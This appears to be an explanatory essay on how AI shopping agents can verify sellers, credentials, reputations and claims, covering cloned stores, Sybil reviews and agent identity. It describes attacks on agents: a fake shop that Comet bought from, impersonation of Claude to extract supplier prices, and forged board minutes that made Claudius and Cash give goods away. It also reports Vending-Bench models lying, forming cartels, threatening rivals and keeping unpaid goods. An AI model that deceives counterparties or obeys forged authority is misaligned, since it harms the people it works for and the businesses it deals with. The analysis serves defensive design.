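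A valid signature on an agent's card proves that the key holder approved its exact text, which helps when the card comes through a directory where somebody could have edited it. But anyone can copy a signed card, so the receiving agent has to send its requests to the address in the card and check the certificate there, instead of replying to whoever presented the card. If the agent fetches the public key from the same domain as the card, the signature adds little to the certificate, because a fraudster can sign their own card with their own key. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) points out that A2A builds on the web's existing security, including certificates, and inherits its limitations.

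Anyone dealing with an agent also needs to know which program is answering. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) examined A2A and similar schemes and found that they all assume an honest host, meaning whoever controls the computer on which the agent runs. None of the schemes verifies that the configuration an operator declares is the one that runs. A card could name a careful model from a well-known developer while the host runs a cheaper one, edits its answers, or types them himself. Grigor and colleagues cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

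### Decentralised identifiers and credentials

A decentralised identifier, or DID, is an identifier that its owner creates from a key pair instead of renting it from a domain registrar. A public file called a DID document lists the owner's current public keys. In the design by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, this file sits on a distributed ledger, a shared database that several organisations run together. To check the shop's DID, the household's agent sends the shop's agent a random number. The shop's agent signs it, and the household's agent verifies the signature with the public key listed on the ledger. Because the number is new each time, an eavesdropper can't reuse an old reply. The shop can also replace a lost or old key without asking an authority or changing its identifier.

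A DID proves only that its holder controls it. The DID document contains no identity attributes, which Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues consider a privacy advantage. But this also means that a famous handbag maker's DID looks much like one a counterfeiter has just created.

Everything else has to come from credentials, which are signed statements by third parties. The brand might sign the statement "the holder of this DID may sell our bags until December 2027". The shop's agent stores the credential in a digital wallet and, when a buyer asks, sends it in a package that it signs with its own key. The household's agent then has several things to check:

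- The signature on the package matches the shop's DID.
- The credential is about that same DID, and not about another shop's.
- The issuer's signature is valid, and the credential hasn't expired or been withdrawn.
- The issuer is someone the agent trusts to make this kind of statement.

Ordinary software can do all of this except decide whom to trust. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues call that decision organisational trust, and their scheme assumes it has already been made.

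A credential signed by the brand is good evidence that a shop is entitled to sell its goods. But a counterfeiter can create a second DID, claim it is the brand's, and use it to issue himself a credential whose signatures all verify. The agent therefore needs to know the brand's correct identifier instead of the shop's. This is progress because an agent with the correct identifiers of a few hundred brands and trade bodies can check far more shops than that, and people can maintain a list of a few hundred entries with some care. Browsers use a list of trusted certificate authorities in the same way, and a directory of vetted sellers works on the same principle.

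Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues built a prototype with four agents in two separate domains, using models from OpenAI. The models followed plain-language instructions to decide which step of the procedure to take next, and called other software for signing and checking. The prototype showed that the scheme is technically feasible, but the researchers also report limitations when a language model is in sole charge of the security procedure. They gave it that role because a credential may contain free text, such as a written reference, that needs interpreting. That is a fair reason to let the model read the reference, but not to let it decide whether to check the signature. The signature check has a yes-or-no answer, and a prompt injection might cause the model to skip it.

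| Evidence | Control | Name | Entitlement | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificate | Proves control of a web address | Open, although a more expensive kind names a registered company | Open | Open |
| Signed agent card | Proves that a key holder approved the text; the address in the card needs its own certificate | Open, unless the agent already knows the firm's key | Open | Open |
| DID | Proves control of the DID's key | Open | Open | Open |
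| Credential tied to a DID | Depends on the DID check | Settled, if a trusted issuer vouches for the name | Settled, if the issuer can grant or confirm the right to sell | Open, apart from what an issuer knows of past conduct |

### From a name to an address

In the known cases of AI tools sending shoppers to fake stores, the fraudsters only needed the tool to give their web address when asked about another business, and they didn't break any cryptography.

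Podqi asked tools including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy particular brands. More than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website, CBS News reports. That is worrying, but the figure doesn't measure how likely an agent is to buy from a fake shop, because it combines three faults that aren't equally dangerous. An "infringing" site might deliver real goods that violate a trademark, and an "invalid" one may not be able to take payments. An answer can also draw on one bad site among several good ones. Podqi sells monitoring for intellectual property infringement, so it benefits commercially from a high figure.

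CBS News also cites Spokeo, a data aggregator that sells searches people use to check on strangers. Spokeo found 65 online stores that copied the sites of 60 brands, including UGG, L.L. Bean and Converse. The figure doesn't show how common such stores are, because it covers only those found by one company with a commercial interest in the problem. According to Microsoft research cited by CBS News, AI has cut the time criminals need to set up a fraudulent shop from days or weeks to minutes.

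One of these stores used the address converseshop.us.com. In the article, Spokeo's co-founder, Harrison Tang, warns about .us, the American country domain, but this address ends in .com. The fraudster used a name under us.com, a domain whose private owner sells such names to the public. People read an address from the left and see "Converse shop, US", but software should read it from the right, because the ending shows who issues the names. This catches addresses that use dots to mislead people, but it doesn't help with us-stussy.com, an ordinary domain that somebody bought.

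The clearest case so far is that of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer that went into administration on 21 January 2026. The clothing chain Next bought it, and the original business stopped trading. Ask Silver, a free scam-checking service, later asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags. The answer contained products, prices and links, and some of the links led to clones of the retailer's site offering discounts of up to 80%, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026). Ask Silver also found clones of the homeware chain Dunelm's site. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that the fraudsters were exploiting confusion about the collapse and sale, because people were still searching for Russell & Bromley by name.

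National Trading Standards, which coordinates consumer protection in England and Wales, reports that clone shopping sites took payment for goods that never arrived and got hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. Its *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* lists addresses including duneilmuk.com, whose misspelling a shopper might well notice, and russell-and-bromley.com, which spells the retailer's name correctly. An agent can't tell from the text alone whether that second address or the retailer's own, russellandbromley.co.uk, is genuine. The correct answer also changed in January, when the firm changed hands, so a language model whose training data ended before then would have been out of date even if it had learned everything correctly.

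How the clones got into the answers is less clear. National Trading Standards blames "poisoning", in which criminals plant malicious documents in the data that developers use to train a model. Jones said only that this was possible. In support, National Trading Standards cites a 2025 paper by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, who found that a fairly small and roughly constant number of documents can plant a hidden behaviour in language models of very different sizes. But in their main experiments, the behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is very different from recommending a particular handbag shop. It seems more likely that ChatGPT's search function simply found the cloned pages, as any search engine might. OpenAI's response fits this explanation, because it removed the sites from its search index, which would not have repaired a poisoned model. Deleting an address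 from an index is much quicker and cheaper than retraining a model, though the fraudster can register another address.

A model can also give a wrong address when no fraudster is involved. In 2025 the internet-security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to the websites of 50 brands. The answers contained 97 different domains. The right brand owned 64 of them, 5 belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive. The last group is the most troubling, because a criminal could ask the same question, register an address the model made up, and wait for visitors. This evidence is limited because Netcraft asked about login pages rather than shops, the models are now old, and the company earns money by having phishing sites taken down. An agent that looks up addresses instead of recalling them should make this mistake less often,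 but it can still be misled by cloned sites in the search results.

An agent also can't count on recognizing a fake shop once it arrives there. In August 2025, the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop with an AI website builder and told Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. In others, it refused or asked the user to finish the purchase by hand. Guardio had directed Comet to the shop, so the experiment didn't test whether Comet would have gone there on its own. Guardio also sells protection against scams, and Comet was only weeks old at the time, so the demonstration doesn't provide a failure rate for the agents of late 2026.

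### Evidence that an address belongs to a firm

National Trading Standards advises shoppers to look for details of the registered company on a website. This catches lazy fraudsters, but a more careful one copies a real firm's company number, which passes a check because the firm exists. Since a fraudster can write anything on his own site, an agent needs the firm, or someone who knows the firm independently, to confirm that the site's address belongs to the firm.

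For the handbag, such a link might be the brand's own list of stockists, if the agent has the brand's web address from a reliable source. For Russell & Bromley after the sale, it might be a page on Next's website. A receipt or label from an earlier purchase would also work, because a fraudster would have to get into the house to change it. Many company registers, including Britain's, can't provide the link because they don't publish firms' web addresses. All of these checks cost far less than the agent's £35 limit for this shop.

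British banks already help payers check who will receive a bank transfer. Under Confirmation of Payee, the payer enters the recipient's name along with the account number, and the recipient's bank replies that the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match. When the company agent is about to pay £20,000 to a new supplier of machine parts, this check will often expose an invoice on which a fraudster has put his own bank details. But a fraudster can still pass the check if he registers a company with almost the same name as the supplier and opens an account for it, much as Carroll did with Stripe. A matching name also doesn't show that the supplier has any machine parts.

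When an agent buys from the same firm again, it can avoid the search by keeping the address and key from a deal that went well. Programs for logging in to remote computers have done this for decades, storing the other computer's key at the first connection and warning the user if it changes. The first connection remains a risk, and a stored address can become unsafe later. If a retailer closes and lets its domain lapse, anyone can register it and obtain a new certificate, and an agent that returns to the old address will be dealing with a stranger. So the agent should treat an unexpected new key, or news that a firm has been sold, as a reason to establish the name again.

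### Agents that misstate what they are

An agent can impersonate someone else to another agent in a single sentence. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, in which four agents run competing vending-machine businesses. The agents buy from the same suppliers, can see one another's inventories, and can write to each other, as founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund explain in *Reality*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. One round was called "US versus China", and Petersson dates it to the release of the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM model. Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026).

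In this test, which pitted teams against each other, agents running on GLM-5 reportedly told agents running on Anthropic's Claude that they were Claude too, and the Claude agents shared their supplier prices with them. A competitor who knows what a rival pays its suppliers also knows how far that rival can cut its own prices. The impersonation is less well documented than the round, and a single match would be weak evidence of how often agents lie about this or believe the lie. The example is still useful, because the claim to be Claude should not have influenced the Claude agents at all.

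An impostor can claim to be Claude as easily as Claude can, so the claim fails Spence's test for a signal. The claim can also be false without any intent to deceive. A language model can't inspect itself to find out who made it. It produces a name because of the text it was trained on, or because its operator put the name in its instructions. In December 2024, users noticed that V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often introduced itself as ChatGPT, probably because its training data included text that ChatGPT had written. The same could be true of GLM-5, so the claim alone doesn't show that its agents were trying to deceive anyone.

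An agent can't confirm that it is dealing with Claude by quizzing the other agent about its style or knowledge, because an impostor can pass the questions to a real Claude and relay the answers. A signature proves which key the sender holds, but not which model produced the message, because the same key can sign the output of any model.

An agent's operator can prove which model wrote a message, with some effort. Grigor and colleagues propose that the operator publish an Agent Identity Document, which specifies the agent's configuration and the kinds of proof that others should expect. Many agents use a model that runs on its developer's servers, and for these the researchers recommend what they call Web Proofs. When the operator's computer calls the developer's server over an encrypted connection, a notary takes part and certifies the record of the exchange. The operator can then black out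 secrets such as passwords and show the record to others, who can verify that the text came from that server. In the researchers' tests, calls with such a proof typically took less than three times as long as ordinary ones.

These proofs have limits, most of which Grigor and colleagues state themselves. The proofs hold only if the model's developer and the other outside services behave as specified. They can't stop the host from delaying messages, or from running the agent ten times and showing only the result he likes. Unless the proof also covers the instructions, the host could tell a real Claude to write "I am on your side" and present a genuine record of that answer.

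Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that a malicious operator could register a valid DID for an agent, build a good reputation and then secretly replace the model. They criticise an earlier scheme that stores a fingerprint of the model in the DID document, because the fingerprint is only a label that an outside issuer vouches for, and anyone who compromises the issuer can have a different model certified. Their framework adds a cryptographic link to a person responsible for the agent and a record of the agent's behaviour, which others can compare with what the declared model should do.

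Comparing behaviour avoids the need for special hardware, which Ramil and colleagues deliberately leave out so that the framework works widely. But it can detect a replacement only if the new model behaves differently in ways that someone is measuring, and only after it has begun to do so. A substitute that imitates the original until a £20,000 order arrives would pass. The link to a responsible person is probably more useful to a buyer, since it gives the buyer somebody to pursue whichever model was running. (Sellers face the reverse problem with a buying agent, where the main issue is what its principal has authorised.)

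Even if a GLM-5 agent really had been Claude, and had proved it, that would have been a poor reason to trust it. Petersson told Latent Space that Claude Opus 4.6 had lied, exploited another agent's desperate situation and formed price cartels in the simulation. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, turned a competitor into a dependent customer and then threatened to cut off its supplies. Petersson thought that the competitor was also a Claude. Other developers' models are no safer to trust by name. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported that all three of these newer models deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it had not paid for. No real supplier lost money in these simulations, but they are a good reason not to infer honesty from a model's name.

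Two agents that run on the same model usually work for different principals, whose instructions and interests differ. The Claude agents in the team test needed to know which team the other agents were on, which didn't require knowing anything about models. Before the match, the organisers could have given each agent a credential naming its team. An agent asking for supplier prices would then have had to present its credential and sign a random number with the matching key. A GLM-5 agent on the other team could not have used this check to prove that it was on their team, whatever it believed itself to be.

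## Reputation: what past dealings can and cannot show

Suppose the household's agent has confirmed that the shop offering the £275 handbag is a real firm and has the brand's permission to sell its bags. The agent still doesn't know whether the shop will send the bag. The usual evidence is reputation, a record of past dealings that buyers use to predict future conduct. The record can show, for instance, how often a seller's parcels went missing. A seller can also lose a good reputation by cheating, so even a greedy one may have reason to deal honestly.

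### What a good name is worth to a seller

Let π be the shop's profit on each honest deal, and let δ, the discount factor, be what £1 of profit from the next deal is worth today. It is less than 1 because the money comes later and the next deal may never happen. If cheating once would end the shop's business, the shop would lose δπ from the next deal, δ²π from the deal after that, and so on. The total is δπ/(1 − δ), so cheating doesn't pay if:

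one-time gain ≤ δπ/(1 − δ)

Say the bag costs the shop £235, so an honest sale makes £40. If the shop takes the money and sends nothing, it gains an extra £235. With a δ of 0.9, the future profit at risk is worth £360, so the shop does better to send the bag. At 0.8, that profit is worth only £160, so it does better to cheat. The break-even δ is about 0.85. A shop that expects to close soon can have a δ below that, however good its record is.

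How quickly complaints appear also matters. If they appear only after the third theft, a shop with a δ of 0.9 can gain about £637 in today's money from the three thefts, while the later profit it gives up is worth about £292.

Human buyers pay more when a seller has a good record. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues arranged for an established eBay seller to offer matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay more under his usual name, by 8.1% of the selling price, or about £22 on the handbag. In a smaller experiment with new names, one or two negative comments made no detectable difference. Because the same man sold under every name, the main experiment measured how much buyers valued a record, not whether sellers with good records are more honest.

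Sellers also spend money to protect their records. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) mention an eBay buyer who, after a mix-up, received a cheque for more than he had paid and a request not to leave a negative comment. The buyer benefited, but agreeing to the request would have kept the mix-up out of the seller's record. They add that eBay's founder had to urge users to post negative comments when sellers deserved them, apparently because users feared retaliation.

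A better reputation can make a seller more dangerous, because it attracts more business and so puts more of other people's money within the seller's reach. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this effect. In an invented example, a purchasing agent earns a 2% fee on the money it handles each month, with a monthly δ of 0.95. Stealing one month's money gains it 98% of that sum, while the future fees it gives up are worth only 38%. If the theft also costs a fixed £5,000, say in legal fees, stealing pays once the agent handles more than about £8,300 a month. The general result is theoretical and holds when the money within reach grows faster than the value of staying honest.

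### Starting again under a new name

All of this assumes that a cheat loses his future business. If he can return under a new name, and buyers treat newcomers no worse than established sellers, he loses nothing, so any gain makes cheating worthwhile.

Friedman and Resnick studied this using a game where strangers meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate get 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 and the partner loses 1, and if both cheat, both get nothing. Some players leave after each round and new ones replace them. When names are permanent, everyone can cooperate as long as no more than half the players leave each round, because players can punish a cheat the next time they meet him. If players can change their names freely, a cheat can avoid this punishment by coming back as a newcomer.

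The threat that everybody will stop cooperating for ever after a single offence can restore full cooperation, but then one vandal, or one honest player who presses the wrong key, ends all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that with a small, steady rate of malice or error, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built up a record.

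In the handbag example, dues might mean that buyers pay a shop with a new name only after the bag arrives, and then only the £235 the bag cost it. During this period the shop has nothing to steal and makes no profit. With a δ of 0.9, the dues must last 11 deals before an established shop would rather stay honest than cheat and start again under a new name. But an honest newcomer has to go through the same 11 deals, and loses about £274 in profit. This is the social cost in Friedman and Resnick's title, and honest newcomers bear it because buyers can't tell them from cheats who have changed their names.

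Dues matter more when the seller is an AI agent, because its operator can copy the software, rename it and resume trading almost immediately. Gatta and colleagues distinguish an agent's protocol identity, such as an entry in a registry, from its economic identity, the person or firm that bears the consequences. A cheat who gives up a protocol identity keeps his money and software, and can register again.

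A cheat may not need a new name, because one bad rating hardly changes an average of 2,000 good ones. Gatta and colleagues show that cheating can be more attractive when the cheat keeps his old name with a slightly worse record than when he has to start again with no record.

### One person, many reviewers

When names are easy to create, one person can also write many of the reviews. In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to outvote or outrate honest participants. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed why this is so hard to prevent. He was writing about networks of computers that guard against a faulty member by giving the same task to several others, which is useless if one person controls them all.

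Two strangers can directly prove that they aren't the same person only by doing something that one person couldn't do alone. For example, a review site might make each new reviewer's computer solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop ten minutes. Someone with a thousand laptops can still pass as a thousand reviewers. If reviewers don't all have to solve their puzzles at the same time, someone with a single laptop can create 144 reviewer accounts a day.

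Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If three members' word is enough to admit someone, a fraudster who gets three false identities accepted can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to check identities, except under unrealistic assumptions, for example that everyone has nearly equal resources and that all members check newcomers at the same time.

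### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries of AI agents on public blockchains, shows what can happen when names and reviews cost almost nothing. It defines three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file in which its owner describes it and lists the addresses where others can reach it.
- The Reputation Registry lets clients publish scores for an agent. The only people it bars from rating an agent are the agent's owner and authorised operators.
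- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as running the same computation again.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every event from the first two registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base between their launch in early 2026 and 13 May 2026. They found no working Validation Registry on these blockchains.

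| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

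Most of the registered agents were placeholders. More than 49,000, nearly all on BSC, were identically described as an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent". Xiong and colleagues say in their abstract that 3 to 15% of agents had a "live" service, but they counted services listed in the agents' files, so the share that worked may be lower.

To find Sybils, the researchers traced which account first sent cryptocurrency to each reviewer's wallet, and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source. Two strangers might have bought their first coins from the same exchange, so a shared source isn't proof, and the researchers call the groups candidates for coordinated campaigns. But some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets then did nothing more. On BSC, 20 reviewers with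 a common funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents.

The purpose of these reviews isn't always clear. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BSC. An agent's score on one blockchain was also a poor guide to its score on another. Among 159 agents with reviews on both BSC and Base, the researchers found no significant correlation between the two scores.

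The cost in the last row is the network fee for publishing one review. For the median agent on each blockchain, one review with a score of 100 lifts the plain average to 90. That review wouldn't sway a buyer who ignores unknown reviewers, and some agents would need more than five such reviews to reach 90. However, the registry accepts scores far outside the range from 0 to 100, so one extreme score can move any plain average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would bring that average to about zero.

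ERC-8004's designers anticipated part of this problem. They warned against averaging everyone's reviews and required buyers to choose which reviewers to count, but services to help buyers choose did not yet exist. There was also little money to steal so far. Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could attribute to them, the median had received $0.70. That is still 259 times the cost of a review, but the study did not establish that anyone had lost money because of a false one.

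Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that a trustworthy score must meet. The Reputation Registry met none of them.

| Condition | What they found | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Scores measure the same thing on the same scale | Ratings out of 5 and out of 100 stood beside revenues in dollars | A list of labels with fixed units and ranges, and one standard overall rating |
| A few false reviews can't move the score far | One extreme value could move any plain average | Medians or trimmed averages, limits on values, and a cap on each reviewer's influence |
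| Each review reflects a real interaction | Between 98.7% and 100% of reviews cited no payment or task | A reference to a payment or task that others can verify |
| Manipulation costs more than it can earn | A review cost less than six cents | Deposits, or weights based on payments, so that influence costs more when more money is at stake |

They also recommend a standard test of whether an agent is active and a default filter that limits the influence of reviewers who share a source of funds.

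These repairs would help to different degrees. A median resists false reviews only while they are in the minority. Flagged reviewers wrote 41% of the reviews on Ethereum, but 96% on BSC and 93% on Base, so they would mostly control the median on those two blockchains. A fraudster can get around the funding filter by funding each wallet from a different source, though this takes more effort. A proof of payment helps only if someone checks it. On Base, reviewers claimed to have one for 770 reviews, and the researchers flagged 92.6% of these, the same share as among reviews with no evidence.

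Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the proposal. Some developers have already built parts of the repairs into their own software. For example, a version called Nuwa limits scores to between 0 and 100, and a service called Helixa calculates its own scores for agents on Base. The standard seems to have kept its open design. *AgentValve* (October 2026) still calls it a proposal, and Gatta and colleagues write that it does not require any single way of combining reviews.

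### Changes behind a name, and copies that share one

A record is most useful if the person or system that earned it is still doing the work. This is usually roughly true of a human seller, but Ramil and colleagues warned that an AI agent keeps its ratings even if its operator secretly replaces the model. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that older reputation systems such as EigenTrust assume fairly stable identities and don't directly deal with replaced code. An agent may also change without its operator doing anything because, as Gong notes, it may rely on a model, a data provider and a wallet operator that other companies control.

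Suppose a selling agent has completed 300 deals without a failure. If the deals are independent and nothing has changed, a buyer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its deals fail. If the operator then installs a new model, the old deals are still evidence about the operator and the warehouse, but not about how the new model handles orders. A buyer who starts counting again needs 23 deals without a failure to be 95% confident that the seller meets the handbag's threshold of 0.87. These calculations don't apply to a seller who has planned all along to cheat on the 301st deal.

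The owner can change too. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the reviews belong to the agent's number. A fraudster could buy a good record instead of earning one. However, Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which sellers who plan to leave a market stay honest because they hope to sell their name. Buyers could keep this benefit and reduce the danger by restarting their count of reviews when the owner changes, if the registry shows when that happened.

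A human salesperson can deal with only so many customers at once, but an operator can run a thousand copies of a selling agent under one name. Suppose the handbag shop normally sells 20 bags a week and its weekly δ is 0.9, so its future profit is worth £7,200. If its copies take 1,000 orders before the first buyer complains, and it sends nothing, it gains £235,000. Such a rush is more likely if buying agents all read the same score and choose the same shop. Even if the copies are honest, a fault in their shared model can affect every deal at once.

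An operator can instead give each copy its own name and keep only the lucky ones. If he starts 100 agents that each fail in one deal out of five, about 11 will have perfect records after ten deals by chance, and he can retire the rest. A buyer who sees only those 11 will think they are much more reliable than they are. Both problems are easier to manage if the record is tied to the operator and lists all his agents, including the retired ones, with the date of each model change.

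Even an accurate record may cover the wrong kind of work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A buyer placing a £20,000 order for machine parts learns little from a seller's thousand successful sales of phone cases. The paper suggests replacing a single reputation score with a set of signed credentials, each covering one kind of work.

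### Paid reviews and costly names

ERC-8004 is a largely unfair test of reputation, because it combined free names with reviews from people who had bought nothing. A system that accepted reviews only from real buyers and made new names expensive should do much better, but both measures have to cost a cheat real money.

A review backed by proof of payment can still be fake, because sellers can buy from themselves. Suppose a marketplace processes every payment, accepts reviews only from buyers and keeps a 10% commission. A shop that buys its own £275 handbag to post a fake review gets £247.50 back and loses £27.50, so 200 fake reviews cost it £5,500. On a payment system with almost no fees, it would get nearly all its money back. The deterrent is therefore the part of the payment that doesn't return to the seller. The shop can still recover the £5,500 by cheating 24 customers, so the marketplace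 also has to notice the thefts before then.

An entry fee means that every new name costs money. If buyers discover a cheat after one deal, a fee of £235 removes the gain from stealing the price of one handbag, so buyers can trust newcomers at once. But someone who wants to sell only five bags, at a profit of £40 each, would earn £200 and lose money by joining. Friedman and Resnick recognise this drawback and propose once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A certificate provider gives each person exactly one name for a particular market, without revealing who the person is. A cheat then can't come back under a new name, and honest newcomers don't have to pay dues. The scheme depends on a provider that everyone trusts to tell people apart, which is the kind of authority Douceur thought such systems needed. For firms, the provider would have to identify the people in charge, since one person can register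 many companies.

*AgentValve* tries to limit Sybils without such a provider. Participants extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and a fraudster who creates more identities doesn't increase the total trust that honest agents extend to his part of the network. This probably puts newcomers who don't yet know anyone at a disadvantage. *AgentReputation* (2026), which proposes a system for agents that write and review software, also lists newcomers' lack of a record among its unsolved problems.

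Buyers can also limit a seller's dealings according to its record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes graduated authority, in which agents with little reputation get more supervision and face limits on transaction value. A marketplace could use the repeated-dealing condition to set such a limit. For the shop with £7,200 of future profit to lose, it could allow at most 30 unconfirmed handbag orders at a time, because stealing the money for all 30 would gain the shop £7,050. The limit could rise as the business grows. This works only if the shop can't open a second account and take another 30 orders.

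The household also has its own purchase history, which strangers can't alter with reviews from false identities. This history covers few sellers, and the familiar shop could still change hands or decide to cheat. But if that shop has already delivered ten bags, its record is one reason it can be sensible to pay it £40 more for the same handbag.

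## Verified information: origin, truth and independence

The household has never bought from the £275 shop, so the agent has to go by what other people have written about it. It may find a signed product description, a magazine review and a certificate for the leather. A shop would probably call all of these verified, but the word can refer to three different properties:

- Known origin: the agent can establish who made the statement, and that nobody altered it on the way. This is also called provenance.
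- Truth: the statement matches the facts.
- Independence: whoever made the statement doesn't gain if the agent believes it, and isn't repeating someone who does.

A statement can have one of these properties without the others.

| Statement | Known origin | True | Independent of the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's signed description, which calls a plastic bag "full-grain leather" | Yes | No | No |
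| An unsigned forum post, which correctly says that the clasp breaks | No | Yes | Unknown |
| A laboratory's signed report on a bag it bought itself, which names the wrong leather by mistake | Yes | No | Yes |
| The shop's unsigned note that the strap is synthetic, which it is | Not proven | Yes | No |

The signature on the shop's description of the bag is valid whether the bag is leather or plastic. The forum post's claim that the clasp breaks is true, even though the post is unsigned.

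An agent can check by computation where a statement came from, but it can rarely check whether the statement is true before the bag arrives. To judge whether the statement is independent, the agent has to find out who wrote it and who paid for it, so it usually needs to know the origin first. The shop may have written an anonymous review itself, for example. But the agent can reasonably believe the shop's note about the strap, because a shop has little to gain by inventing a defect.

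### Counting sources

Several favourable pages are much stronger evidence than one, provided that they are independent of each other as well as of the shop. Suppose that half the unfamiliar shops making such an offer are fraudulent, so the odds that this one is honest start at 1 to 1. Suppose also that a reviewer writes a favourable page about 80% of honest shops and 40% of fraudulent ones. Each such page is twice as likely if the shop is honest, so it doubles the odds. With five independent pages:

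odds = 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

The probability that the shop is honest is then 32/33, or about 0.97, well above the 0.87 needed to buy the handbag. If four of the pages are copies of the fifth, the agent has only one reviewer's judgement. The odds are then 2 to 1, a probability of about 0.67, so the agent shouldn't buy.

Multiplying is correct only if, once we know whether a shop is honest or fraudulent, one page's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Copying breaks this condition. If each of the other four pages has a 50% chance of being a copy of the first, the five together multiply the odds by only about 5.5, which leaves the probability at 0.85. If the shop itself wrote the original, the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many copies there are, because a fraudulent shop could have published it as easily as an honest one.

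Comparing the wording of articles will catch only careless copying, because a language model can turn one press release into five different articles for almost nothing. Asking what each writer observed is more useful. A review adds evidence if the reviewer bought the bag and photographed the stitching, but not if they only read the shop's website.

### Forged documents in the vending projects

False claims about rules and official positions can also change what an agent does, as customers of a shop run by an AI agent repeatedly showed. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It set prices and dealt with staff over Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which staff, without forging anything, talked the agent into giving them discount codes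 and a few free items, including a tungsten cube.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added a manager agent, which eventually became chief executive under the name Seymour Cash. During the vote on the manager's name, an employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had chosen "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius believed the claim, although the employee gave no evidence. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive. The project's overseers had to take back control and give the job to Cash.

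Reporters at the Wall Street Journal went further when they tested both setups in late 2025. According to Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, nearly 70 journalists had access to the first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. One of them, Rob Barry, accused Claudius of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

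After a week, the newsroom got the second version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had Cash as its manager. For a while, Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Then another reporter, Katherine Long, gave it a PDF stating that the shop was a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the paper's employees. She also forged minutes of a board meeting that listed people in the chat as board members. In the minutes, the board suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Cash. After some discussion, Cash accepted it, and everything was free again.

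The agents never established where these documents came from, even though the person who supplied them stood to get free goods if the agents believed them. Delaware's company register could have shown whether such a corporation existed, but not what its board had decided. To find that out, the agents would have had to ask someone they already knew to be in charge.

In Anthropic's shop, the manager, Cash, reduced discounts by about 80% and halved the number of giveaways. But it also tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Cash's approval of a forged document was therefore little independent evidence that the document was genuine. Making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them helped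 more, because this brought in information that the customer hadn't written.

The agents treated a true claim the same way as the false ones. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Cash cancelled the plan. The law is real, but Anthropic doesn't mention either agent checking the claim, and an invented law might have persuaded Cash just as well.

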